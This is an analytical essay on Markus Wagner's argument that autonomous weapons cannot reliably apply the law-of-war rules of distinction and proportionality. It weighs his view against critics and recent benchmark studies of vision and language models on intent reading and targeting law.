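# Markus Wagner on distinction, proportionality and machine targeting judgment

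## Wagner's writings and the rules of war he applies

Markus Wagner argues that two basic rules of the law of war, distinction and proportionality, require judgments of context and value that a machine may be unable to make. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. If Wagner is right, armed forces could lawfully use an AWS only in rare cases.

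Wagner is an international lawyer who works mainly on trade and other economic law. He was at Miami from 2009 to 2016 and has been at Wollongong in Australia since 2018 (University of Wollongong, *Markus Wagner*). His main texts on autonomous weapons date from the Miami years. In 2011 he spoke on the subject at Oxford in *The Battlefield from Afar* and published the article "Taking Humans Out of the Loop", which Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, cited among the works on whether such weapons are legal. *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), his chapter in a book edited by Dan Saxon, works through distinction and then proportionality, with examples for each. *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), his paper for the American Society of International Law, covers the same two rules. *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014) adds the ethics of autonomous weapons and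 their effect on political decisions to go to war. In *New Technologies Symposium* (2019), Wagner reviewed a book edited by the British military lawyer William Boothby and called Boothby's middle position on autonomous weapons sensible.

### Three classes of unmanned weapon

When Wagner began writing, public debate centered on drones. The United States military had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,000 a decade later, and its annual spending on them rose from $667 million in fiscal year 2001 to $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2012. Wagner saw these aircraft as a step toward autonomous weapons, and cited a 2009 Department of Defense roadmap that anticipated "a high level of autonomous tactical behavior". To distinguish these future weapons from existing ones, he classified unmanned systems as remotely operated, automated or autonomous.

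Remotely operated systems have a person at the controls throughout. Wagner's examples are the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper, armed American drones that crews fly by satellite link from ground stations, sometimes thousands of miles away. Some critics of these aircraft report that commanders launch attacks they would otherwise have forgone, because none of their own soldiers is at risk. But a person still decides whether and how to attack, even when one operator commands several vehicles, and the line of responsibility stays clear.

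Automated systems run without an operator, using data that people enter beforehand. Wagner's examples include the V-1 and V-2 rockets that Germany fired at Britain in the Second World War, modern sentry guns, sensor-fused ammunition and the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft that can stay up for more than 30 hours and fly either automatically or under remote control. Automated weapons can detect the threat they are designed to counter, then fire or detonate in response to certain cues. Wagner acknowledges that these cues already raise a problem of distinction, though people have often done a great deal of work on the system before deploying it.

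Wagner defines an autonomous system as one that identifies and engages targets without being programmed to hit a specific object. A crew may refuel and arm it, but the software then determines which targets to engage, how and when. In his 2014 article, Wagner wrote that such a system would select and acquire a target, choose a route to it, and determine whether to use a weapon and, if so, which one. He wrote that no one had deployed such a system in combat as of 2012.

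The line between automated and autonomous systems is the hard one to draw. A sentry gun that fires on cues selects and attacks targets without further human input, so it is an AWS under a definition based only on those two functions, but Wagner classes it as automated. He later offered predictability as a criterion. Quoting another author, he wrote in 2014 that automation presupposes that one can accurately predict what a device will do from its programming and commands; a fully predictable system is "arguably not autonomous". According to a note in *Beyond the Drone Debate*, the same AWS may also run automatically or under remote control, so the three classes are ways of operating a machine at least as much as they are kinds of machine.

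Why should only the autonomous class raise Wagner's problem? With a Reaper, somebody watches the scene and triggers the launch. With an automated weapon, the people who load the data for a particular target can still weigh that particular attack before they send it off. With an AWS, Wagner argues, the decision "shifts to the programming stage". The people who write the software, or who settle the rules that go into it, must make in advance the choices that a soldier would have made in the field, including the choice whether an attack is proportionate, and they must make them for situations that they have not seen. (The shift also makes it harder to say who answers for an unlawful killing, which became a large part of the 2014 article.)

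### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers usually call the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It is written on the assumption that people will be killed in war. Reeves and Thurnher (2013) describe it as a balance between military necessity and humanity, in which commanders may use enough force to accomplish the mission but must take humanitarian considerations into account. They consider it dangerous for either principle to take priority over the other.

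Wagner starts from the same picture and admits that lawyers disagree considerably about where the balance lies. He argues that interpretation has shifted from a military-centred approach toward a humanitarian one, and he sees a trace of this in the field's successive names, from "law of war" to "law of armed conflict" to "international humanitarian law". He finds it somewhat counterintuitive that this shift coincided with mass atrocities against civilians in Cambodia, the former Yugoslavia and elsewhere. Theodor Meron, a former president of the international criminal tribunal for Yugoslavia, had written hopefully in 2000 of the "humanization" of this law. Wagner's 2014 title changes Meron's word to "dehumanization".

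Wagner applies Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions for international armed conflicts. Under the general rule in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

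Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article also counts an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality, although the Protocol never uses that name and does not define "excessive". Because the rule compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, a bad outcome alone does not make an attack unlawful.

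Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A weapons depot qualifies by its nature, and a mountain pass may qualify by its location. "Purpose" means the military use the enemy intends for an object, and "use" means what the enemy is doing with it now. A civilian building can therefore become a lawful target when troops move in. If doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Article 50 sets a similar presumption for people.

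Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. Even after an attack has been ordered, it must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Civilians must also receive effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Wagner also mentions article 36, which requires a state to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but he does not use it in his argument in the 2012 chapter.

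The United States, whose weapons and plans supply most of Wagner's examples, has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty does not bind it. Customary law, however, binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the matter. It consists of the rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law obliges them to. Wagner has strong authority for treating distinction as one of these rules. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, counted it among the "intransgressible principles of international customary law", and the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission later found that article 48 expresses custom. Wagner noticed only one commentator who appeared to doubt this. To show that proportionality is also customary, he relies on scholars, and he adds that the Supreme Court of Israel strongly affirmed that the principle applies in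 armed conflict. He confines himself to rules that hold in civil wars as well as in wars between states, so his conclusion is meant to apply to nearly every conflict in which a state might want to use an AWS.

### The argument in outline

Wagner does not number the premises himself. Put in order, the argument of *Autonomy in the Battlespace* runs like this:

1. An AWS must operate in compliance with both distinction and proportionality.
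2. For that, somebody must turn the two rules into code that a computer can apply in a given situation.
3. Code handles quantitative assessment well and qualitative assessment badly.
4. Distinction and proportionality both require qualitative assessment.
5. Armed forces can therefore use an AWS lawfully only in rare cases.

Premise 1 holds because most IHL rules govern what an attacker does, whatever the technology, so a new kind of weapon gets no exemption. Wagner still held this view in 2019, agreeing with Boothby that existing weapons law is the standard for judging new weapons.

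The second premise requires more than translating the Protocol, because armies also issue rules of engagement. These are orders on when soldiers may use force, and they can be stricter than the law and can change during a war. Wagner points to Afghanistan, where foreign forces changed their conduct considerably after several strikes on civilian targets and pressure from the Afghan government. An AWS's software would have to reproduce such changes, with different settings for how aggressively it may act, all within IHL.

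Wagner's argument depends mostly on the contrast in premise 3 between quantitative and qualitative assessment. Quantitative assessment means measuring, or matching against set values. Some existing weapons compare an object's shape and dimensions with stored characteristics and attack once enough of them match. Wagner expected such matching to become accurate enough for certain types of target in the near future. He does not define qualitative assessment, but his examples include both interpreting a situation and weighing things that have no common measure, which are rather different abilities. A soldier who sees that boys running up with ceremonial daggers are only chasing a ball has interpreted the situation correctly. A commander who asks whether destroying a tank is worth the deaths of civilians has to compare values, and could understand the situation perfectly and still not know the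 answer. Wagner cites the engineers Tony Gillespie and Robin West, who wrote in 2010 that proportionality highlights the difference between quantitative and qualitative decisions and "the need for human decision-making".

Premise 4 is a claim about law and could be true regardless of advances in computing. Premise 3 is a claim about technology, which Wagner mostly limits to the time of writing. He says that computers are "traditionally" better at quantitative tasks and that a judgment may be impossible for an AWS "at this time". In the 2014 article, he again tied the conclusion to "current technology" and recommended that states not deploy fully autonomous systems until the developing country has ascertained that they meet the legal requirements and the ethical and political questions have been answered satisfactorily. The 2012 chapter goes further only on proportionality, where Wagner remarks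 that the limits may last beyond the foreseeable future.

In the rare cases where Wagner thinks an AWS would be lawful, the target is remote, the potential for civilian involvement is minimal, and both facts are certain when the mission begins. He thinks this excludes the very large majority of operations, and concludes that the law would in practice leave AWS "useless". The abstract of his *Autonomy in the Battlespace* supports this conclusion by adding that, even where an AWS would be lawful, it offers no benefit over the weapons armies already have. That is a military judgment, and the legal argument does not depend on it. The abstract also treats the two rules less equally than premise 4 suggests. It says that AWS may be able to satisfy distinction under certain conditions, but that it is unclear whether they can satisfy proportionality.

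## Distinction between lawful targets and civilians

Wagner's argument about distinction is based on the difference between recognizing an object and knowing its legal status. A camera and a computer can identify a bridge, but whether an army may attack it depends on facts that may not appear in the picture.

### Objects that change status

Under the article 52 test, a road bridge outside a town is not military by nature. It may qualify as a military objective by location, since a river crossing is one of Wagner's examples of a place that an army may need to hold. It may also qualify by purpose if the enemy plans to move tanks across it next week, or by use if military supply trucks are crossing it tonight. Even then, destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. If the enemy has withdrawn for good and no longer needs the crossing, that advantage may be gone, in which case the bridge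 is a civilian object again even though it looks the same.

The bridge's status therefore depends on traffic, the enemy's intentions and the attacker's own plans. Wagner writes that such cases require "a higher level of analysis" than attacks on plainly military targets, and he gives broadcasting stations and energy networks as other examples. Staff officers could give a machine some of the missing information, such as the campaign plan. But if they decide beforehand that the bridge is a target, they have made the legal judgment themselves, and a weapon programmed to hit it is not autonomous in Wagner's sense. The difficulty he describes arises when the machine has to work out what the enemy is doing with the bridge.

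Military hardware is easier to classify, which is why Wagner concedes that stored profiles may soon suffice for certain targets. A tank is military by nature, so recognizing it mostly settles whether it is a lawful target. The philosopher Nathan Wood goes further in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He argues that in regular wars between states, telling lawful from unlawful targets is largely a matter of object recognition, and that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. He admits that some anti-tank weapons may mistake construction or farm vehicles for armor.

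### People and the rule on doubt

An attacker may target combatants because of their status, even when they are not fighting, unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Medical personnel and chaplains are also protected. Anyone who is not a combatant is a civilian. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer may be a lawful target while burying a bomb in the road but protected before and afterwards.

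Direct participation can be hard to see. Wood's examples include acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone and carrying supplies to combat units. People can also appear to be participating when they are not. Wagner mentions children whom fighters force to transport weapons, and people who carry rifles for hunting or protection. He considers the line between civilians and participants hard to draw even for humans.

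Surrender is different because the law requires a visible sign. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and Wood points out that soldiers do this through recognized acts, such as laying down their arms and raising their hands. A machine can look for those acts without inferring a state of mind. Civilians have no comparable duty to signal that they are harmless, so Wagner's argument is stronger for them.

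Wagner concludes from the presumption of civilian status that programmers must make an AWS abort its attack in case of doubt. In *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher read the rule less strictly. They think the presumption applies only when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They sketch how software might apply this standard by estimating the probability that a person is a combatant. A small body, possibly a child's, would lower the estimate, while a weapon would raise it. The system would hold fire if doubt reached a set level. Commanders could adjust that level before launch, allowing more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. Schmitt and Thurnher expect such software to be very difficult to develop.

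The scheme protects civilians only if the software's estimate reflects the real uncertainty. A program that treats every rifle as strong evidence of hostility will assign a high probability of being a combatant to a hunter and attack. A strict threshold cannot correct that error, because the error is in the probability itself.

### Canning's proposal to attack only weapons

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, tried to avoid the problem by restricting the targets. *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006) proposed that machines attack only the enemy's weapons and that human operators take control when forces needed to target a person. A machine could first use non-lethal means to make a fighter abandon a weapon, then destroy it. Canning cited as precedents the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the CAPTOR mine,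 which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine but ignored surface ships. Canning wrote that such systems target "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", although people may still die as a secondary consequence.

Wagner replies in a footnote that the proposal may reduce the danger somewhat, but he does not see how it helps a person who carries a rifle for safety or hunting. That rifle is a civilian object, and an attack on it could easily kill its owner. The reply works well for small arms, whose status depends on who holds them and why. It is weak against Canning's naval precedents because civilians do not carry anti-ship missiles.

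### The boys with the kirpan

Wagner models his main example on a case in Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello's 2012 chapter "Robotic Warfare". Soldiers are fighting insurgents in a village whose inhabitants carry the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh blade, for purely religious reasons. After a tip that insurgents are hiding in a home, a unit prepares to enter, but no insurgents are there. Some boys carrying kirpans run after a ball that one of them has kicked toward the gate. Their father realizes what is happening, screams at them in a language the soldiers do not understand, and moves toward the gate to protect them.

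An observer could see two armed attackers approaching quickly and a third, agitated person running to join them. To see that there is no threat, the observer has to infer that:

1. the blades are religious objects in this village, although they could also serve as weapons;
2. the people carrying them are children;
3. the boys are running after the ball, and the soldiers merely happen to be near its path;
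4. the father is shouting at the boys, and is neither threatening the soldiers nor ordering an attack;
5. his face and movements express fear for his children;
6. the tip was wrong, or at least does not apply to these three people.

These inferences depend on one another. An observer who takes the kirpans for weapons is more likely to see the run as a charge and the shout as a command. Wagner wrote that telling a weapon from a symbol, a frightened face from a threatening one, and children at play from hostile people was far beyond the abilities of robotics at the time.

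Yet a machine might spare the family without making any of these inferences. Schmitt and Thurnher note that unmanned systems do not need to protect themselves, so designers could make one wait until somebody attacks. Wood writes that, to distinguish among people without uniforms, an attacker often has to hold fire until they commit violence or otherwise take a direct part in hostilities. Wood thinks software can often check whether people are armed and how they are using their weapons. But this check still involves judging whether a boy who runs toward soldiers with a blade is using it against them, and a machine accompanying vulnerable soldiers could not always wait to find out.

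Waiting also has a military disadvantage. In *Army of None*, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a real case in which a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around an American team in Afghanistan with two goats. She was reporting the team's position by radio to Taliban fighters, who arrived soon after she left. A machine that waited for visible violence would have lawfully treated her as a civilian, but it would have missed the warning. The kirpan example is therefore a much stronger objection to machines that fire on signs of a threat than to machines that fire only in response to an attack.

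Wagner also assumes that soldiers would interpret the scene correctly, and he gives no evidence of how often they do. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. They argue that the law cannot demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. Wood adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and a pilot has much less of it than an infantryman in a trench. Wagner's example places the machine at the gate, where a human observer has unusually good information.

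### Where and how a weapon is used

Schmitt and Thurnher separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, had already separated the two in reply to Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Both texts use the example of the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but an army could lawfully use them against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an AWS that cannot distinguish lawful targets from civilians at all may lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes.

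Wagner already accepts most of this in his exception for remote targets. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that an anti-personnel AWS designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants. They also require that its users be able to confine it geographically and, arguably, limit how long it operates. In 2013 they described software for recognizing human intent as still at an early stage.

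The remaining dispute is partly about how common the permissible settings are. Wagner had Afghanistan in mind and expected civilians and fighters to mix in the great majority of operations. Wood, writing during the war between Russia and Ukraine, gives more weight to campaigns against tanks, aircraft and ships. Wagner's own exception allows more use in a war of that kind, though it would often not cover a front line that runs through towns.

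Wood also argues that the usual definition of an AWS is too broad. It covers missile defenses and homing torpedoes that navies have used for decades, so the claim that AWS cannot distinguish lawful targets from civilians is false for many weapons that meet the definition. This is a fair objection to claims about all AWS, but it mostly doesn't apply to Wagner, who puts such weapons in a separate "automated" class.

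The other complaint fits Wagner better, because he often writes as though the machine itself must comply with distinction. According to Wood, distinction governs attacks, and the duty falls on the people who launch them. Wood gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city that usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the drone does not violate distinction, because its user directs it at the headquarters, and that the user must choose it over the bomb because it will kill fewer civilians.

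The obvious objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner near the target, whereas the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood replies that a machine executes a process and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, so the only attack is the human decision to deploy it. How the law treats the cleaner's death depends largely on this claim, and Wood acknowledges that a core legal contention in the article is controversial. If the whole deployment is a single attack, a commander may count predictable misidentifications as incidental harm. If each engagement needs its own lawful target, shooting the cleaner is the failure Wagner fears. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets supports Wagner, at least where a person could check each target without endangering the mission.

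### What current AI changes

Wagner was writing about pre-programmed software. Current vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a scene. Such a model can connect the kirpan with Sikh practice even if no programmer anticipated it. This weakens the claim that computers can handle only quantitative matching. Much of the dispute then becomes about how often models misread a scene, and under what conditions.

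Researchers test how well people and models read intentions by asking questions about short videos. On one such test, IntentQA, people answered 78.49% of the questions correctly, according to *IntentVLM* (2026), so human judgment is an imperfect standard even in ordinary footage. Because a model can score well by exploiting biases in the questions, *IntentQA* (2026) adds five "contrast sets" to check whether the model's performance is stable.

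Other tests still show weaknesses. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that several leading models did worse than people at inferring the mental states of characters in short films. In *MOTOR-Bench*, Yuan, Järvenoja and Heikkala (2026) tested models on 1,440 clips of people learning together. The models had difficulty inferring mental states from visible behavior, though a system of several cooperating agents improved on the best single model. A drone watching the village from a distance might have only video, and *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that performance drops significantly under that condition, though its own method recovers some of the loss.

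Unfamiliar scenes cause larger failures. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compared eight models on normal images and on images that defy common sense. Three open models fell from about 80% accuracy to between 35% and 37%, and closed models lost about 30%. The three open models are small and date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also tested older models, the best of which scored about 65% on one target-recognition dataset. These were general models, whereas weapons designers would normally train a system for its particular targets.

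Higher average scores would not by themselves establish that a model is reliable in combat. Suppose a system observes 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so roughly five out of six people it flags will be civilians. Soldiers with the same error rate would flag the same proportion of civilians. But an average also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. An enemy can imitate whatever a model uses as a sign of civilian status, and every machine that runs the model may then make the same mistake. To settle Wagner's question, researchers would have to compare models with trained soldiers on the same combat scenes, including deceptive ones, whereas the video tests above use films, everyday footage and study groups.

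Training data can also lead a system to misjudge particular groups. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that a system may treat groups of armed men as targets where people carry rifles for hunting or festivities, or treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status where migrant workers commonly use them. It may also fail to detect people who rarely appear in its data, such as wheelchair users. They consider the risk of misidentification most acute when fighters wear no uniform. Their example of a low-risk use for an AWS is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians, which is close to the exception Wagner allowed in 2012.

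## Proportionality between civilian harm and military advantage

Even if a weapon correctly identifies an enemy tank, attacking it may be unlawful because the tank is beside an apartment block. Wagner expects proportionality to be at least as hard to program as distinction, since the machine would have to judge how much civilian harm destroying the tank would justify.

### The words of the test

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I both compare the incidental harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" to civilians with the military advantage "anticipated". Incidental harm is a side effect of attacking a lawful target, and it includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", so a commander cannot count a vague hope that the strike will shorten the war.

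Because the civilian harm and military advantage being compared are both forecasts, the outcome of an attack does not determine whether it was proportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack was lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive. By the same logic, a reckless strike that kills nobody may still have been unlawful.

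The Protocol leaves the difficult word, "excessive", undefined. Schmitt and Thurnher write that judging whether harm is excessive does not mean counting dead civilians against dead fighters. On quantity, they say only that the law tolerates more harm as the expected advantage grows. Wagner agrees that even extensive civilian casualties may be lawful, but he finds no support in the Protocol's language for the suggestion that only clearly disproportionate harm counts as excessive, and he rejects it. He reports that the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 1979 for an objective standard. Wagner thinks such a standard might have been desirable, but article 51 does not supply one.

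### Three stages of an attack

Wagner quotes the legal scholar Judith Gardam, who applies proportionality to the choice of target, the choice of weapon and the conduct of the attack. For the tank beside the apartment block, a commander first decides whether destroying it justifies the likely civilian losses. The commander then compares weapons, because a large bomb may be disproportionate where a small missile is not. Finally, the crew must carry out the attack without negligence or unnecessary casualties, for instance by waiting until a bus has passed.

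An AWS would have to do all of this in software. Wagner writes that programmers would need either to anticipate every targeting decision or to write rules for weighing "a myriad of factors". The machine would also have to predict the effects of each available weapon and check whether a less harmful one could achieve the same goal.

If a missile and a bomb would both destroy a tank, choosing the less harmful one does not require judging what the tank is worth. Wagner says this comparison may be easy in the abstract but much harder when civilians are close and circumstances keep changing. Better sensors and models could reduce that difficulty because it is a problem of prediction. Deciding whether to attack at all requires a value judgment, which arises again whenever the situation changes before impact.

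### Why Wagner doubts that anyone can program the test

Wagner argues, in part, that civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure. He cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor. The committee wrote that one "cannot easily assess the value of innocent human lives" against a military objective.

Civilian harm and military advantage also change during an operation. Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagree with Wagner about much else, give examples. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front.

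People also disagree about how to judge proportionality. Wagner cites a case from P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* in which a general watched two hours of video, streamed to his office on another continent, and ordered the destruction of a compound although civilians were there. Insurgents had been entering and leaving with their weapons in plain view, and the general reasoned that this should have warned the civilians that the compound was now a legitimate target. Wagner calls this application of the law debatable at the very least, and asks whose analysis programmers should turn into code if a senior general can reason this way.

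The general's reasoning confuses whether the compound was a military objective with whether the civilians inside it were still protected. The insurgents' use of the compound may well have made it a military objective, but civilians who stay in one do not lose their protection, so their expected deaths still count. If the general gave them less weight because they had not left, lawyers could identify that as an error and programmers could keep it out of the software. Two officers who both count every civilian could still disagree about how many deaths the target justifies, and that disagreement would be harder to resolve.

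De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) measured that kind of disagreement in *Unreliable Protection* by asking participants how much collateral harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics who specialize in law or the ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors, but neither expert group reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them find the "coefficient" that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

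This is good evidence for Wagner's claim that there is no single set of proportionality assessments to program. It is hard to reconcile with his further claim that humans are better suited to the task, because it suggests that civilians' protection already depends heavily on which officer decides.

Programming may still be possible. The committee on the NATO bombing proposed using the relative values that a "reasonable military commander" would assign. It expected such commanders to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate, but it thought close cases would be open to argument. Under this standard, an attacker needs a defensible answer, and there may be several, so a state could choose one reasonable set of values and program it. Wagner's point about changing circumstances is harder to answer, because values that were reasonable at launch may produce an unreasonable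 attack an hour later.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps separate what software can calculate from what a person has to choose. The example is much simpler than the law, which does not score military advantage in points or require commanders to average possible deaths.

Suppose a strike has a 70% chance of killing 2 civilians and a 30% chance of killing 10. The expected number of deaths is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Suppose also that the commander scores the military advantage at 5 points. Whether the strike is allowed depends on how many deaths the commander accepts per point:

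| Advantage | Deaths accepted per point | Limit | Strike with 4.4 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Permitted |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Forbidden |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Forbidden |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Forbidden |

At an advantage of 5, the decision to strike depends on whether the commander's limit is above or below 0.88 deaths per point of advantage (4.4 ÷ 5). Two commanders with limits on either side of that figure will disagree even if they accept the same intelligence and forecast. If the advantage falls to 2, perhaps because the enemy has begun to retreat, both must call off the strike.

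Software can compute the average of 4.4 if it has sound probabilities. Better sensors would improve those probabilities, but they could not determine whether the exchange rate should be 1 or 0.5, because that is a choice about values. Using an average also involves a smaller, less obvious choice. A commander who considers a 30% risk of ten deaths especially serious could reject the strike even at the more permissive rate.

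### Limits set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher offer the strongest reply to Wagner, beginning with civilian harm. American forces already use a procedure called collateral damage estimation. It accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the probability that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Because the procedure relies on objective data and algorithms, Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an AWS could perform a similar one.

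The estimate of civilian deaths determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports two approval thresholds that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Neither number was a legal limit, so a strike could be unlawful below it or lawful above it.

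To account for military advantage, Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set a maximum level of collateral damage for each type of target before launch. They suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. If conditions did not justify even that, the commander would not send the weapon. Operators could also change the limit remotely during the mission. Later systems might automatically raise it for a tank in a large formation or lower it for one driving away from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that choosing the figures would be very subjective, but they note that the law already gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment.

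In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, Brenneke (2018) considers expected collateral damage relatively objective and notes that software can already calculate it. But he finds anticipated military advantage too complex and subjective for software to calculate, and concludes that humans must stay in or on the loop.

Even the calculable half of the proportionality judgment depends on information about where civilians are. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) describe a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that saving time does not make the information more accurate.

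Preset limits answer Wagner's claim that an AWS would be useless almost everywhere. Where the value of a target is fairly stable, as with tanks in a major battle, a low limit could keep attacks within what any reasonable commander would accept. But anyone who relies on such limits concedes his central point, because a human makes the value choice. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that, for the immediate future, people will make the proportionality decision when they launch, program or update the weapon, and will remain fully responsible for it.

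The remaining dispute is over how far ahead a person may make that choice. In the worked example, the advantage is 5 points, so a cautious commander who accepts 0.5 civilian deaths per point would set a limit of 2.5, which allows a strike expected to kill two civilians. If the advantage then fell to 2, the limit should fall to 1, but a machine with the old setting would still attack. An operator could correct the setting only while the communications link worked, and Schmitt and Thurnher want autonomy partly because enemies may jam that link. If the link were jammed, only a very low limit or a machine that can judge advantage for itself would be safe. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to make such judgments robustly any time soon.

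Numerical limits can also influence the people who set them. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces quantification in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI and warns that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. For example, hurried staff could come to treat a maximum of one civilian per tank as permission to harm one civilian for every tank.

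### Tests of language models

A language model could read a description of a strike and give an opinion on whether the civilian harm would be excessive, without anyone first specifying how much harm a given military advantage justifies. Armed forces may soon ask for such opinions. According to the University of Amsterdam's *LEGAID*, the US military requires its officers to use the GenAI.mil platform, and the Dutch forces have their own model, DefGPT. One anticipated use is assessing the legality of planned operations.

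Knowing the proportionality rule is easier than applying it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One sample question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues found models less reliable on questions that required them to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty.

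Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse openly unlawful requests, and most did. Refusing such requests doesn't require weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Wagner's question by asking nine models to write plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the applicable legal constraints in 92.0% of cases, while the worst, a small model that can run on a laptop, complied in 31.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38% of the total. Even the strongest models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several tactical objectives. For models that could reason at length before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when they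 did so.

Three of the nine language models being tested also graded these plans, using checklists in which military law experts had broken down proportionality and other principles into specific items. To check this method, Li and colleagues had five models judge 27 scenarios and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The checklist raised the models' agreement with the experts from 71.1% to 88.9% and reduced the share of lawful plans they wrongly condemned from 20.0% to 6.2%. The sample is small and covers more than proportionality, but the models did much better when people had already settled the standards, which is roughly the division of labor that Schmitt and Thurnher propose.

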